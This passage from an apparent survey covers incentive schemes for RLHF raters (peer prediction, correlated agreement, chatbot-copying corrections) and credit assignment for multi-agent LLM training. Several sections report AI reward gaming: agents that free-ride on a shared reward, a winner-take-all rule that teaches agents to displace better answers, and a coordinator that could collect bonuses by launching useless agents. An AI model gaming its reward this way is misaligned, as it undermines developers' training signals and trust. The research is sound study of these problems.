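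The method has a drawback for users, who regularly receive an answer from a weaker model. It also relies on everyone asking a similar mix of questions. If the stronger model is much better at programming but no better at poetry, a careful user who asks only for poems will look careless. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who reads closely and prefers the shorter ones will also look careless, while a user who always clicks on the longer answer will look attentive.

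## Paying raters according to how their answers relate to those of others

Gold questions require answers that the developer already knows, and repeated items can't expose a careless rater whose answers are consistent. Peer prediction instead scores raters by comparing their reports with one another. If two raters read the same pair of responses carefully and one notices a wrong date, the other is more likely to notice it too, which makes their reports correlated. The reports of two raters who guess have no such correlation, so a correlation is evidence of work even if nobody finds out which response was better.

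### Predicting another rater's report

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the first such method in 2005. The developer treats each rater's report as a forecast of what another rater will say, then pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy.

Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, give an example whose numbers also fit the rating of AI responses. Suppose 70 per cent of responses are good, and a careful rater approves of a good response 80 per cent of the time and of a bad one 10 per cent of the time. A rater who approves of a response should then expect another careful rater to approve of it with probability 76 per cent, and a rater who disapproves should expect 34 per cent. The developer knows these figures, so it treats each report as a forecast of the probability that another rater will approve, 76 per cent for "approve"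 and 34 per cent for "disapprove". If it pays raters for the accuracy of these forecasts, measured by squared error, a rater who approves expects an error of 0.18 after an honest report and 0.36 after a lie. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium.

The method requires the developer to know all these probabilities and every rater to believe they are correct. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating them from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that if people gave honest ratings in the past without any incentive, the developer has no problem to solve, and if they didn't, the estimates will be wrong.

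Raters can also earn more by ignoring the responses. If everyone always approves, the developer still forecasts a 76 per cent chance of approval each time, so the error is always 0.06, compared with an average of 0.20 for honest raters. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that when two raters judge a single item with two possible answers, any method that asks only for their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

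Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the developer to know the probabilities. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer, for example that 70 per cent will choose A. Raters earn more for accurate predictions and for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. They can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than other people do. A rater's best guess at which answer the group will underestimate is therefore their own.

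The truth serum still assumes that raters start from the same beliefs, and it works only with a large enough group. Witkowski and Parkes allow beliefs to differ by asking each rater for a prediction before and after seeing the item, then working out the rater's opinion from the change. Their method handles only two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that methods of this kind will be widely adopted, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and the forms are cumbersome. Most later work asks raters only for their answers.

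### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest such rule, output agreement, pays raters for matching labels, so raters who all choose A earn the maximum.

When one answer is much more common than the other, the rule can fail even if everyone else is honest. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, give the example of labelling messages of which only 5 per cent are toxic. Suppose careful raters are right 90 per cent of the time. Most messages that look toxic to one rater are then false alarms, and there is a 64 per cent chance that another careful rater will call such a message harmless. The first rater can therefore expect to earn more by calling it harmless too, and the developer loses the toxic labels it was looking for.

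### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a correction that removes the reward for uninformative answers. It works as follows:

1. Give two raters several items each, with at least one item in common.
2. Pick a shared item, and give both raters a point if their answers to it match.
3. Pick one of the first rater's other items and a different one of the second rater's, and take the point away if those two answers match.

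The raters don't know which items the developer will use for which step. On average, each rater's score is the probability that their answer matches another rater's answer to the same item, minus the probability that the two raters' answers to unrelated items match.

Suppose two raters are each right 80 per cent of the time, and A is the right answer to half of the items. They match on a shared item when both are right (64 per cent) or both are wrong (4 per cent), so they match with probability 0.68. On unrelated items they match half the time, so their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Two raters who always answer A get 1 − 1 = 0, and two who flip coins average 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In the toxicity example, honest raters average 0.06, while raters who call everything harmless get 0.

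The rule rewards effort as well as honesty. If one rater reads a share e₁ of the items and guesses on the rest, and the other reads a share e₂, each scores 0.18 × e₁ × e₂ on average. Suppose reading an item takes effort worth 10 cents. If the other rater reads everything, a point must be worth at least 56 cents to make reading worthwhile. If the other rater reads only half the items, a point must be worth at least 1.11 dollars, because reading an item earns nothing on average when the other rater guesses on it.

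Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that when there are two possible answers and careful raters tend to agree, raters earn more by being honest than by any other combination of strategies, except that two raters who both swap the answers on every item earn the same as honest raters. Shnayder and colleagues consider such swapping unlikely in practice because it takes coordination and earns the raters nothing extra.

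### Rating scales

A choice between two responses needs only two possible answers, but many developers also ask raters to grade a response or say how much better one is than another. The correction can fail on such scales because neighbouring grades are correlated. If one rater gives an essay 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to give it 1 or 2. Two raters can then raise their scores by both reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2.

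Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this is using 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given each other's work on 104 questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee carried over to about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and to none of those with more.

Their solution, correlated agreement, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers i and j, the developer calculates

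Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same item) − P(i) × P(j).

The first term is the probability that one rater answers i and the other answers j when they judge the same item, and the second is what that probability would be if their answers were unrelated. The two answers count as a match whenever the difference is positive. A 1 and a 2 now count as a match, so raters gain nothing by merging them. The developer then applies the same subtraction as before.

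Shnayder and colleagues proved that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty under this rule, and that answering without looking always pays less. This guarantee, which they call informed truthfulness, is slightly weaker than Dasgupta and Ghosh's, because some careful but imprecise reports may pay the same as honest ones. For example, if "better" and "much better" match the same set of answers from other raters, a rater has no financial reason to distinguish them. About half of the course questions had grades that were interchangeable in this way.

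The developer needs to know which answers from different raters are correlated. If it estimates this from the reports, the number of items required by Shnayder and colleagues' guarantee grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a five-point scale requires about 16 times as many items as a two-way choice. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) points out that this estimation requires each rater to judge a large number of items. The developer can get enough data by pooling reports from many raters, but only if it assumes that they all judge alike.

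### When raters copy the same chatbot

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives nothing to raters who always answer A, but it rewards any shortcut whose answer varies from item to item. If two raters paste every pair into the same chatbot and it gives both the same answers, half of them A, they match every time on shared items and half the time on unrelated ones. They score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times the honest raters' 0.18.

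A lone rater may also gain from copying. When everyone else is honest and right 80 per cent of the time, a rater who copies a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.24. The developer gains nothing by paying for these labels, because it could have asked the chatbot itself.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues correct for this by having the developer collect a chatbot's answers to the items, then apply correlated agreement separately to the items where the chatbot chose A and those where it chose B. When the developer subtracts agreement on unrelated items, it uses only items on which the chatbot gave the same answer. Two raters who copied the chatbot now match on every shared item and on every unrelated one, so they score 0. Honest raters still earn something for seeing what the chatbot missed. If the chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to theirs, they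 score 0.15.

The correction is less complete when the chatbot's answers vary. If it gives its usual answer only 90 per cent of the time, two raters who each ask it separately still score 0.12, because their answers have more in common with each other than the developer's sample reveals. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore prove two results, with different assumptions:

- **Any kind of cheating.** The developer's sample has to account for almost all of the link between one cheater's answers and another's, and between cheaters' answers and the truth. No cheating strategy can then gain more than a small amount.
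- **Naive cheating.** On each item, the rater either answers honestly or doesn't, in which case the rater copies the chatbot or guesses. Here it is enough that, after the correction, honest raters' answers are more closely linked to each other than copied answers are to honest ones or to other copied ones.

The result for naive cheating doesn't cover a rater who reads the responses, consults the chatbot as well, and combines the two.

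They tested the assumptions on two datasets. In one, five workers had each judged whether 3,459 comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons of language model responses, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, supplied the chatbot answers. The assumption for any kind of cheating generally failed, because separate answers from the same model remained linked. The weaker assumption generally held as long as the developer's answers came from the model that the cheaters used. Before the correction, GPT-4's labels could be more closely linked to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other, but the correction reversed this.

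Zhang, Pang and colleagues then replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth gave the most common label nine times in ten. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Chance would give 50 per cent.

| Labels | Output agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Corrected for the chatbot |
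|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 66% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive | 80% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic | 60% | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| Preferred response | 65% | 68% | 70% | 85% |

The correction made little difference to labels for harmful comments but a large difference to preferences, which matter most for RLHF. In the least favourable tenth of cheater mixes, correlated agreement fell to 43 per cent or lower on preferences, ranking cheaters above real raters, while the corrected score fell only to 77 per cent. Chatbot answers to half of the items were usually enough for the corrected score to do better than uncorrected correlated agreement.

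This was a favourable test, since the developer used the same model as the cheaters. If the developer isn't sure which model to use, Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest result. When cheaters all use different models, or only guess, older methods such as Dawid–Skene work well and may do better than this score. The test also treated every original rater as honest, although some may have cheated. It measured only detection, and nobody was paid based on the score, so the test doesn't show whether such pay would stop people from copying.

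The correction is more expensive with a more accurate chatbot, because honest raters earn points only where they add something to the chatbot's answers, and they have less to add when those answers are better. The table uses the same raters as before, who are right 80 per cent of the time and whose effort costs them 10 cents per item.

| Chatbot accuracy | Honest rater's average score | Pay needed per point |
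|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.56 dollars |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.66 dollars |
| 90% | 0.065 | 1.54 dollars |
| 99% | 0.007 | 14 dollars |

Yin and colleagues found the same problem with paying for accuracy when the AI is nearly always right. Zhang, Pang and colleagues add that if chatbots became much better than people, the links that remain between people's answers after the correction might no longer reflect the truth, so the score could reward shared mistakes. They intend the method for questions on which human judgement is the standard.

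### Raters who need to reach a threshold

All these guarantees concern a rater's average score. Many raters care about something else, such as scoring high enough to earn a bonus or keep their job.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that correlated agreement can reward laziness when raters care about more than their average score. Suppose two raters judge two items, each item serves once as the shared item and once as an unrelated one, and the final score is the average. A rater who always answers A gets exactly 0. If both raters are honest and right 80 per cent of the time, each gets 1 with probability 23 per cent, 0 with probability 72 per cent and −1 with probability 5 per cent. An honest rater still averages 0.18, but one who would lose the job at −1 may prefer to answer A every time.

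They propose a stricter standard, stochastic dominance. If the other raters are honest, honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, including people who dislike risk. None of the existing methods they examined meets this standard without strong assumptions about how raters' answers are related.

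A developer can make any truthful method with bounded scores meet the standard by using the score to set a rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of −1 gives no chance, 0 gives an even chance, and 1 gives certainty. Since there is only one prize, a rater does best by maximising the chance of winning it, and honesty does that. The drawback is that winning depends much more on luck than on effort. In the two-item example, the honest rater wins 59 per cent of the time and the lazy one 50 per cent.

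Splitting the items into groups and holding a separate lottery for each recovers some of the lost precision. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues measure precision by how much the average score rises with effort, relative to how much scores vary by luck. Even with separate lotteries, correlated agreement keeps only about half its original precision.

Their own method, enforced agreement, avoids lotteries when there are two possible answers. The developer decides in advance how many of each answer to count. If a rater gives too many of one, the developer flips the surplus at random, then pays the rater simply for agreeing with others. With 100 messages and a quota of five toxic labels, a rater who calls everything harmless has five labels flipped at random, so they can't gain from overusing the common answer and would have done better to choose the five messages carefully. The method meets the stricter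 standard if seeing an answer makes a rater think others are more likely to give it too, but not for questions with three or more possible answers.

In Zhang, Pennock and colleagues' simulations with 50 raters and 500 items, enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores cost less than any other combination tested, including linear pay based on ordinary peer prediction. Liu and colleagues, whose raters disliked risk, ranked linear pay above bonuses. The simulated raters in Zhang, Pennock and colleagues' study cared only about average pay, and the developer could never charge them money, which rules out the linear contracts that would otherwise be cheapest. Enforced agreement also does nothing about raters who copy the same chatbot, because it counts their matching answers as ordinary agreement.

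### Methods designed for comparing responses

Plain agreement has a better chance of working when raters compare responses than when they label messages as toxic, because if the developer puts the responses in random order, neither A nor B is the usual answer. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, use this to pay raters for rankings, including for RLHF. A rater earns a point for each pair of responses that they and another rater rank in the same order, and loses a point for each pair that the two rank in opposite orders. Four responses make six pairs, so a rater who differs from the other on one pair earns 5 − 1 = 4 points.

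Chen and colleagues proved that honest ranking meets the standard of stochastic dominance, even though raters' opinions may be far more detailed than a ranking can express. The proof allows some raters to be much more accurate than others, but it assumes that nothing distinguishes the responses before the raters read them, and that each rater is more likely to see any two responses in their true order than in reverse. A rater who prefers A to B should then always expect another careful rater to be more likely to agree than to disagree. The assumption fails for a rater who knows that most others would sincerely rank the pair the other way, so the rule can cost honest minorities money.

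The method extends to raters who each see only some of the responses, but the developer then has to score each rater against one randomly chosen colleague. If the developer instead adds up a rater's scores against all colleagues, an honest rater can be more likely than a lying one to get the lowest total, which would matter to someone afraid of losing the job.

Raters could still all earn the maximum by submitting the same fixed ranking, such as the order in which the responses appear. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling the responses separately for each rater and rephrasing them, so that raters have no shared labels to coordinate on. They proved that honest raters then earn more than they would with any other strategy that depends only on what they think of the responses, except that they would earn the same if everyone reversed their whole ranking. But shuffling doesn't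 hide which response is longest, so raters could still coordinate on length. Rephrasing might even out the lengths, but the raters would then be judging text that the model didn't write.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated rankings and on a dataset of people's sushi preferences. Its scores tracked report quality more closely than the scores from the other methods tested. The tests did not include rankings of language model responses.

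Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, designed a proposal specifically for RLHF, called Acyclic Peer Agreement. Their model of raters covers both effort and honesty and uses the same assumptions about pairwise choices as reward models do. They set three aims:

- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility** concerns equilibria in which raters answer without forming a judgement.
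- **ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility** is a version of the truthful equilibrium, with a parameter ω (omega).
- **Effort Competitiveness** concerns the reward for working harder.

When Manyika and colleagues presented the proposal, they wrote that they "hope to prove" that it can meet all three, so it was a research plan rather than an established method. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule came with a proof, but it doesn't cover raters who share a chatbot.

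### Written feedback

Raters sometimes explain their choices in writing, and an explanation can reveal much more about their work than a label can. Older methods can't score these explanations, because no two people write the same text and the developer can't estimate how often each possible text occurs.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on the idea of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, using a language model to supply the missing probabilities. Given one person's review, the model estimates the probability of another person's review of the same item. The first person's score is the logarithm of that probability. A reviewer who points out a real flaw can score higher because this helps the model predict that someone else will mention it.

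A lazy reviewer could also earn points by summarising the item, because a summary would help the model's prediction. A second version therefore gives the model a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, before it reads the review. Suppose the model puts the chance that another reviewer will criticise the experiments at 10 per cent after reading only the abstract, and at 40 per cent after also reading the first review. The first reviewer's score rises by ln 4, or about 1.4. Restating the abstract would leave the estimate at 10 per cent and add nothing to the score.

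Lu and colleagues proved that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are close to the true probabilities. They tested the method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common, and on about 198,000 restaurant reviews. Scores fell on average when every other sentence of a review was deleted. For the conference papers, scores also fell when an AI-written review replaced the human one, and they fell further when GPT-3.5 wrote it than when GPT-4 did. Giving the predicting model the paper's abstract first made both drops larger.

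Because these are differences between averages over hundreds of reviews, they don't show that a developer could fairly set one person's pay by a single score. Lu and colleagues also had to use a language model to rewrite every review in a standard form, because reviews could otherwise earn points for similar style or wording. They acknowledge that the method would be largely unnecessary if AI reviews became better than those of careful experts.

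### Collusion and other equilibria

Every peer prediction method has an equilibrium in which nobody's report depends on the responses being rated, as Shnayder and colleagues note, citing a 2014 result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen. If other raters' reports don't depend on the responses, reading the responses can't help anyone predict those reports. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, raters earn 0 in this equilibrium, so the group would be better off if everyone started reading. But a rater who starts alone still earns 0 and does more work.

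Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people settle on such equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Gao and colleagues as compelling evidence that they do. They also cite a study from the same year by Faltings and colleagues in which the problem didn't appear. One difference is that the second study had many possible answers, which makes it harder to coordinate on one than when raters choose between two responses.

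Raters can collude without communicating, because many could independently find an obvious shortcut such as always choosing the longer response. Suppose the longer response is better 60 per cent of the time, and careful raters are right 80 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to length. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater who uses the shortcut scores 0.06 when paired with a careful rater and 0.5 when paired with another shortcut user. With random pairing, the shortcut pays better than careful work once about 21 per cent of raters use it, even before counting the effort saved. The developer can correct for length, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues do for a chatbot, but only if it thinks of that shortcut in advance.

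Peer prediction also assumes that raters care only about their pay. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. A rater who wants to push the trained model in some direction will accept lower pay to do so, unless the payments are large enough to outweigh that wish.

Gao and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the developer check a random share of reports against the truth to deter collusion. The reward for a correct answer on a checked item, or gold question, has to be large. In the length example, raters who collude earn 0.32 points more per item than honest ones. If 5 per cent of items are gold questions and the shortcut gets 60 per cent of them right, a correct gold answer has to be worth about 30 points to cancel that gain, compared with one point for a match between raters. Using only gold questions in which the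 shorter response is better reduces this to about 8 points, but it wouldn't deter raters who have settled on some other shortcut.

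## AI agents that share one reward and leave the work to one another

AI models can also free-ride when a developer trains several of them as a team and rewards only the joint result. One model can contribute almost nothing and still receive the full reward. Researchers call such a model a lazy agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists free-riding among the main risks of rewarding only the team.

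AI judges that supply ratings for training as a panel could leave the work to one another. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the majority decides. In a panel of three, one judge that starts guessing lowers the panel's accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. In a panel of nine, accuracy falls only from 98.0 to 96.7 per cent, so a reward for the panel's verdict hardly depends on any one judge. Most experiments, however, concern teams that solve maths problems or search for information, so applying their results to judging panels is an inference.

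### How a shared reward can reinforce idleness

The team attempts each problem several times, and training makes every agent more likely to repeat what it wrote in the attempts that scored above average. Under a shared reward, all agents get the same score. If agent A solves the problem while agent B writes nothing, training reinforces B's silence along with A's solution.

Suppose A alone succeeds 70 per cent of the time, B alone 60 per cent, and both together 75 per cent. When A works, B's effort adds only 5 percentage points. Detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent chance of error each way, takes about 1,700 attempts with B working and 1,700 with B idle. If the developer also recorded how A would have done alone on each problem, about 60 attempts would show that B helps. This second estimate assumes that A gives the same answer alone and with B, and that B never turns a right answer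 into a wrong one.

Human raters free-ride because they would rather avoid effort. An AI agent has no reason to avoid effort unless the training objective penalises it, so even a shared reward favours each agent's effort on average. Laziness therefore has to come from noise in the training signal or from a part of the objective that favours doing less.

### Two ways to divide the credit

One way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove the agent and see how much worse the team does. Without agent A, the team's success rate falls from 75 to 60 per cent, so A's credit is 15 points. Without agent B, it falls to 70 per cent, so B's credit is 5 points.

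The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could form. Agent A adds 70 points if it joins first and 15 if it joins second, an average of 42.5. Agent B adds 60 points if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, an average of 32.5.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one agent at a time | 15 | 5 | 20 |
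| Shapley value | 42.5 | 32.5 | 75 |

Removal credit rewards an agent for what the team would lose without it. The Shapley value also rewards abilities that a teammate already has, which can discourage useful specialisation. Suppose B learns to look for A's mistakes. B's success rate when working alone drops to 30 per cent, but the team's rises to 80. B's removal credit rises from 5 to 10, while its Shapley value falls from 32.5 to 20.

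*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training teams of agents on Shapley values. Interchangeable agents get equal credit, an agent that never affects the result gets none, and the credits add up to the team's reward. An agent that makes the team worse can get a negative value. The paper also argues that duplicating a teammate's work earns almost nothing, but that is true of removal credit (how much the team's result would fall without the agent), not of Shapley values. If two identical agents solve the same 70 per cent of problems, alone or together, each has a removal credit of 0 and a Shapley value of 35. The paper includes no experiments.

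Shapley values also require a result for every possible subgroup. With nine agents there are 512 subgroups, counting the empty one, whereas removal credit needs results only for the full team and the nine teams with one agent missing.

### A team in which one agent stopped contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent breaks down a maths problem and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both agents are the same language model with different instructions. They take turns, and every turn receives the same reward, which depends on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or just repeated the planning agent.

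Zhang, Li and colleagues measured laziness by hiding one step from the model and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. A small change meant that the hidden step had contributed little. Both agents contributed substantially before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The agents' combined accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6 per cent, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

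They traced part of the problem to the training objective, which divided the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation so that long conversations wouldn't dominate. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both succeed, each turn in the short one gets three times the weight. Conversations with a lazy agent were shorter early in training, so the objective reinforced them more strongly.

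Zhang, Li and colleagues add that the objective also favours short conversations over long ones when both fail. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns also strengthens the push away from short conversations that fail. The bias towards laziness should therefore be greatest on problems that the planner can usually solve alone.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

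- It stops dividing by the number of turns.
- It gives a bonus to steps that influence the next step. To reduce the effect of wording, it averages this influence over similar steps in other attempts.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent earns a reward if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems for two sizes of model, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

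| Method | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With the original objective, the team did worse than a single trained agent. Correcting the division was not enough to fix this. On four of the problem sets, the smaller model averaged 50.0 per cent with the full remedy. Its average fell to 45.0 per cent when the division was put back, 43.6 per cent without the influence bonus and 47.2 per cent without restarts. Some of these sets are small, and on one of them the gap between 13.3 and 20.0 per cent is two problems. The influence bonus can also reward a step that misleads the next agent, because that step is influential too.

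### Comparing results with and without an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained teams on removal credit. A Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's result alone, so the Thinker gains nothing on problems the Solver would have solved anyway. The Solver needs a different signal, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to grade.

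Removal credit raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points across four models, compared with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, one model improved from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent and another fell from 57.5 to 45.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, and removal credit used more computation than the shared reward. The Thinkers also remained fairly dispensable, since removing them after training lowered accuracy on MATH500 by only 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three teams that Li and colleagues checked.

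*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner hands parts of a question to workers. SHARP nominally bases credit on Shapley values, but calculating them in full is infeasible, so it removes one worker at a time instead. In the earlier example, this would give B 5 rather than 32.5. Each agent's reward also includes the shared result and a score for using tools correctly. SHARP averaged 32.6 per cent on four sets of questions, compared with 30.8 per cent for the best method with a shared reward and 27.9 per cent for a single trained agent.

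### Why rewarding only the selected agent is biased

Some teams work in parallel. Each agent proposes an answer, a program called a router selects one, and the developer grades only that one. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) proved that the winner-take-all rule, which rewards only the agent that wrote the selected answer, is biased, even though it seems to solve free-riding.

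In one example, a router selects agent 1's answer 80 per cent of the time and agent 2's 20 per cent. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Agent 1's contribution is the team's average reward minus the average reward agent 2 would earn alone.

| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Team's average reward | Winner-take-all reward to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
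| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are right, agent 1 earns 0.8 even though it adds nothing. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 does harm but loses no reward. In both cases, agent 1's reward exceeds its contribution by 0.8, the amount agent 2 loses because agent 1 is selected instead. Training on this reward teaches an agent to get itself selected even when another agent's answer is equally good or better. The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers.

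A shared reward has no such bias. Ben-Gal and Tong also show that a developer can subtract from it any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own output without changing the average training update, because the subtraction affects every possible output equally. Removal credit does this by subtracting the result that the other agents would have achieved alone. On average, it therefore trains an agent in the same direction as a shared reward, and it can help only by reducing noise. Shapley values calculated by deleting agents don't generally have this property, as the example of specialisation shows. The proof doesn't cover training methods that also rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, as many do.

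### The nine-agent experiment

Under a shared reward, each agent's training signal includes random variation in all its teammates' results, so the signal gets noisier as the team grows. Before training, Ben-Gal and Tong estimated that removal credit had 41 per cent as much noise as a shared reward when there were three agents, and 9 per cent as much when there were nine.

They trained small language models on school maths problems. Each team of nine had three identical copies of an agent in each of two roles, plus three agents that they didn't train. One copy in each role learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from removal credit, so all three had the same problems and the same teammates. The router selected answers at random, which removed the bias of winner-take-all. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

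| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

Removal credit beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At the highest of these learning rates, 4 of the 10 copies with a shared reward ended more than 5 points below where they started, but none of those with removal credit did. Removal credit also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, but that difference could be due to chance.

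With three agents, accuracy rose by 4.6 points under a shared reward and by 3.4 points under removal credit, a difference too small to be meaningful. When a trained router rarely selected some of the agents, the estimate of removal credit became 15 times as noisy as the shared reward, because the calculation divides by the probability of selection. The experiment can't show whether removal credit prevents laziness, because the agents answered separately and couldn't rely on one another's work.

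### A large team trained on one reward

The best evidence that teams can do without individual credit comes from Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a team of up to nine agents, with one as chief executive and the others as specialists. Every agent received the same reward, with no estimate of individual contributions. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent during training. The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 to nearly 60 per cent.

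This fits the theory that a shared reward is right on average but noisy. Each training update used at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, which averages out much of the noise. A time limit also made it useful to divide the work. But Zarov and colleagues didn't compare the method with individual credit or measure whether particular agents were idle. Much of the team's advantage over one agent came from more computation, since a single agent that could write as much as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain.

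The shared reward also did not make the agents cooperative in general. In a separate game, each agent could keep its tokens or contribute them to a common fund. Contributions peaked at 81 per cent halfway through training, dropped to 31 per cent, and ended at about half. When the game included punishment, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout training.

### What individual credit costs

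Removal credit requires more runs as the team grows. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can coordinate up to 300 agents. Testing a team of that size without each agent in turn would take 300 further runs per attempt. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trained only the coordinating agent and left the others unchanged. Zarov and colleagues report that it did so partly because it was unclear how much credit each agent deserved.

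Moonshot also gave the coordinator bonuses for running agents in parallel and for making sure they finished. A coordinator can earn the first bonus by launching agents that do nothing useful, so the company reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training.

Individual rewards can also make agents work against one another. Ben-Gal and Tong's winner-take-all rule, for example, rewards an agent for displacing a teammate's good answer. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) examines excessive competition among debating models by telling them that only one can win and that the platform will remove the losers. Because this competition comes from instructions rather than training rewards, the study only suggests what training with such rewards might produce.

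A common compromise is to add an individual reward to the shared one. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives the example of a coder and a tester that share a reward for how well the finished program works. The coder also earns a reward for its own code, and the tester earns one if a program known to be correct passes its tests. The tester's individual reward wouldn't be enough by itself, because the tester could earn it by writing tests so easy that any program passes.

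*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) instead combines a bonus for cooperation with a penalty on every agent when the team fails. Suppose success is worth 1 to agent B and effort lowers its payoff by 0.1. B's effort raises the chance of success by only 0.05, so the effort isn't worthwhile. A penalty of more than 1 for failure would make it worthwhile, because success would then be worth over 2 more than failure. However, the analysis assumes from the start that no agent is completely idle.

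### Panels of AI judges

If judges vote separately and the developer knows the right verdict, it can score each vote directly. It needs to divide a shared reward when the judges discuss a case and give one joint verdict, or when it can observe only how well the panel's ratings work in training. To find one judge's contribution to a discussion, the developer would have to run the discussion again without that judge.

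More judges don't necessarily make a better panel, even without free-riding. *Debate as Reward* (2026) uses a committee of AI judges to reward a model for proposing scientific ideas. A committee with three analysts and an evaluator recognised 37 per cent of the good ideas. A version with an extra critic and an extra analyst recognised 20 per cent, which suggests that too much criticism leads a panel to reject good work. The comparison varied the judges' roles and interactions, and did not train them on a joint reward.

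*JudgePanel* (2026) trains one compact judge to do what a group discussion does, instead of running a panel. A single judge has no other judges to leave the work to, though it could still learn bad habits from the discussions used to train it.

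## Models that learn to look better than they are, and scoring them against one another

Even if every rater, human or AI, is careful and honest, a developer still faces inflated outputs, which raters judge to be better than they are. If many raters share the same weakness, training makes the model better at exploiting it, even though nobody intended this.

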